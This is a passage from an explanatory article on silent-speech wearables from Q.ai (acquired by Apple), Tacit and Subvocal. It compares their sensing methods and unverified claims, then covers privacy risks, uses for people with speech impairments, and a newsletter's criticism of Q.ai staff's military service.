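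Radio's one clear advantage over a laser is that it passes through skin and muscle, so it can sense the tongue directly. Q.ai's sensor detects tongue movements only when they also move the cheek. Benster demonstrated the radio approach by moving his tongue with his lips closed, and the words appeared on a screen. This should help distinguish "t" from "k", for example, which use different parts of the tongue. It won't help much with "town" and "down", which Q.ai's sensor also can't tell apart.

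The demonstration is more than Q.ai has shown in public, but it doesn't establish an error rate. Benster has probably practised more than almost anyone else, and Tacit's software replaces words that don't make sense, much like autocorrect. Chris Harrison, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that AI makes these systems more practical because it can fill the gaps in a garbled signal. However, the resulting sentence can read well and still not be what the person said.

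Subvocal is developing glasses that send low-power radio waves into the face, and the returning signal changes as the muscles move, according to International Business Times' *What If You Could Talk To AI Without Saying A Word* (2026). The company is already taking preorders in the United States at $499.

Subvocal's founders claim that their prototypes can process more than 200 words a minute, which is faster than most people talk and more than three times the 62 words a minute that Wilson gives for a 2023 brain implant experiment. The comparison makes Subvocal look better than it should, because the implant had to work from brain activity alone. Speed also means little without accuracy. At 200 words a minute, a system that gets one word in ten wrong makes 20 mistakes a minute. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the prototypes' speed or accuracy.

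| | Q.ai | Tacit | Subvocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Movement of the cheek's skin, by laser | Movement of tongue, lips and jaw, by radio through the head | Movement of facial muscles, by radio |
| Device | Ear clip, earbud or glasses in the patents | Headphones | Glasses |
| Main claim | Reads words mouthed silently | Reads words even with closed lips | More than 200 words a minute |
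| Shown in public | Nothing | Prototype and live demonstration | No outside test |
| On sale | No | No, but taking reservations | No, but taking preorders at $499 |

Tacit and Subvocal have to persuade people to buy headphones or glasses from a company they have never heard of, a problem Q.ai avoided by selling to Apple. But both companies will learn from customers while Apple's team is still working in secret.

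### What the sensor could reveal

A sensor that monitors someone's face all day could record more than the words they want to send. Q.ai's patents cover recognising the wearer, and its filings discuss working out their emotions, heart rate and breathing. Ava asks whether headphones like these would be a pocket "lie detector".

There is little reason to expect a working lie detector. Heart rate and breathing change when people are nervous, excited or climbing stairs, and no one has published evidence that Q.ai can detect what a person feels, let alone whether they are lying. Some of the concern also applies to devices people already own. *Apple Acquires Q.ai Startup for "Silent" Voice Input*, an article on the data-protection advice site Privacy Guides, calls the emotion feature concerning but points out that ordinary cameras can already detect emotions. Friedman mentioned in a talk that Apple's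 AirPods have also recently gained heart-rate monitoring.

But an inaccurate reading can still do harm. An employer who gave call centre workers such headsets might treat "irritated" as a fact about an employee, even if the software was often wrong. People also can't control small movements of their face as easily as they can choose what to type.

The other worry is about words a person never meant to send. One of Q.ai's patents covers acting on an intention to speak, so a device might write down an angry reply that someone began to mouth and then decided against. Subvocal's glasses may carry less of this risk because users must form words deliberately, according to International Business Times.

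How serious these problems are depends on the design, and Apple hasn't published one. Q.ai's patents give a mixed picture:

- **Activation.** In the main design, the camera is always watching, much as a smart speaker is always listening for its name. The alternative of waking the device with a button would be safer but less convenient.
- **Processing.** The wearer's own devices could do the everyday calculations, but adapting to a new owner can involve a server.
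- **Consent.** The patents explain how to recognise a wearer and read their emotions, but a patent doesn't have to say whether anyone would ask the wearer first.

Privacy Guides thinks Apple would probably process the data on the device, because Face ID does. This is a reasonable guess, and Q.ai was already adapting its AI models to small devices before the sale. Ava expects Apple to rely on Private Cloud Compute and to argue that the data never leaves the device. That is a misunderstanding, because Private Cloud Compute sends AI requests from the device to Apple's servers, although Apple designed it to keep those requests private.

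Even if the skin recordings never left the earbud, the words decoded from them might. Someone who silently asked a chatbot about a medical problem would keep the question from the person in the next seat, but the company running the chatbot would still learn as much as if they had typed it.

None of these critics names a law that would apply to a silent-speech sensor. Apple tells investors in general terms that health and biometric data are subject to extra requirements on privacy, security and breach reporting, and that governments can audit its compliance. It also says privacy laws may force it to change a product or leave out a feature. A feature that identifies people by their skin movements would very likely involve biometric data. It is less clear how the law would treat a sensor that only produced text, and Apple might avoid some legal trouble by not using the sensor to detect emotions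 or identify people.

### People who have trouble speaking

The strongest argument for the technology may be its use by people who can't speak easily. Ava mentions people with dysarthria, which is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech. It can result from a stroke, Parkinson's disease or ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling movement. Luigi Occhipinti, a Cambridge professor who works on similar devices, told Ava that Apple's investment confirms that the technology is important for deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

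Some of them would benefit more than others. Q.ai's founders wrote that a user's nerves and muscles must still work, so the device would probably suit someone who had lost their voice box to cancer much better than someone with advanced ALS. People with dysarthria are somewhere in between, because their faces move, but differently from the faces that Q.ai's network would mostly have learned from. The network might need a lot of training data from each of them.

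Ava compares Q.ai's sensor to lip-reading, which is misleading in one respect because the sensor reads its wearer, not the person they are listening to. It could caption a conversation for a deaf listener only if the speaker wore it. It might help deaf people more by giving a clear synthetic voice to those whose speech strangers find hard to follow.

Benster's injuries suggest a larger group of users, people who can speak but shouldn't do it all day. He had spent nearly two years dictating, "bothering people around me", before he decided to build something quieter. For such users, an imperfect device is good enough if it is less painful than typing or talking.

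### Military service and the war in Gaza

Some of the criticism is about Q.ai's people rather than its sensor. In *Apple Just Bought A Sinister ‘Pre-Speech’ Tech Company Implicated In Genocide*, the newsletter Do Not Panic objects that Apple has hired dozens of people who served in Israel's military during the war in Gaza. It also complains that mainstream reports on the sale left this out.

GV, one of Q.ai's investors, said the army called up about 30 percent of the company's employees in 2023. Do Not Panic applies that percentage to the 100 or more people who worked there when Apple bought it, and gets at least 30 people. But Q.ai was probably much smaller in 2023. If it had 40 employees then, the army called up about 12, and some of them may have left before the sale.

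The newsletter then calls these employees "implicated in genocidal acts". It relies on human rights experts' conclusion that Israel committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. Even if that conclusion is right, a call-up doesn't show what any particular person did. GV didn't say where the employees served or in what role, and Do Not Panic gives no evidence about any of them.

The newsletter also describes Maizels as a former commander of Unit 81, a technology unit in military intelligence, and Wexler as a veteran of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, but gives no source for either claim. It cites Barliya's LinkedIn profile for its description of him as a former air force intelligence officer. Maizels did serve in military intelligence, but Wrobel reported in 2010 that he had headed a section of a unit, not the whole unit. He had left the army by 2005, 18 years before the war.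 The newsletter says that all three founders developed their skills by testing technology on Palestinians, but offers no evidence.

Someone might also object to Apple buying any Israeli company during such a war, whatever individuals did, partly because the state taxes the proceeds. Do Not Panic reports that Israel collected about $5 billion in tax when Google bought the security company Wiz for $32 billion. At the same rate, a $1.6 billion sale would bring in about $250 million. The newsletter suggests that politics helped set Q.ai's price, mainly because the price was high for a company without a product, but Apple had commercial reasons to pay it.

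Do Not Panic includes no response from Apple, the founders or the investors. In its own post, GV treated the call-up as a hardship the team had overcome and praised the employees for continuing to work.

The newsletter also warns that governments could use silent-speech sensors to punish people for things they were only about to say. Q.ai's device would be poorly suited to this because it sits about a centimetre from the cheek of someone who has chosen to wear it. Recovering speech from a distance, as Zalevsky and García's team did with laser speckle in 2009, is a more realistic concern. According to Do Not Panic, the head of neurotechnology at Israel's defence research directorate mentioned Q.ai in an interview days after the sale and said the military was working on similar technology. The newsletter doesn't claim that Q.ai took part in that work.
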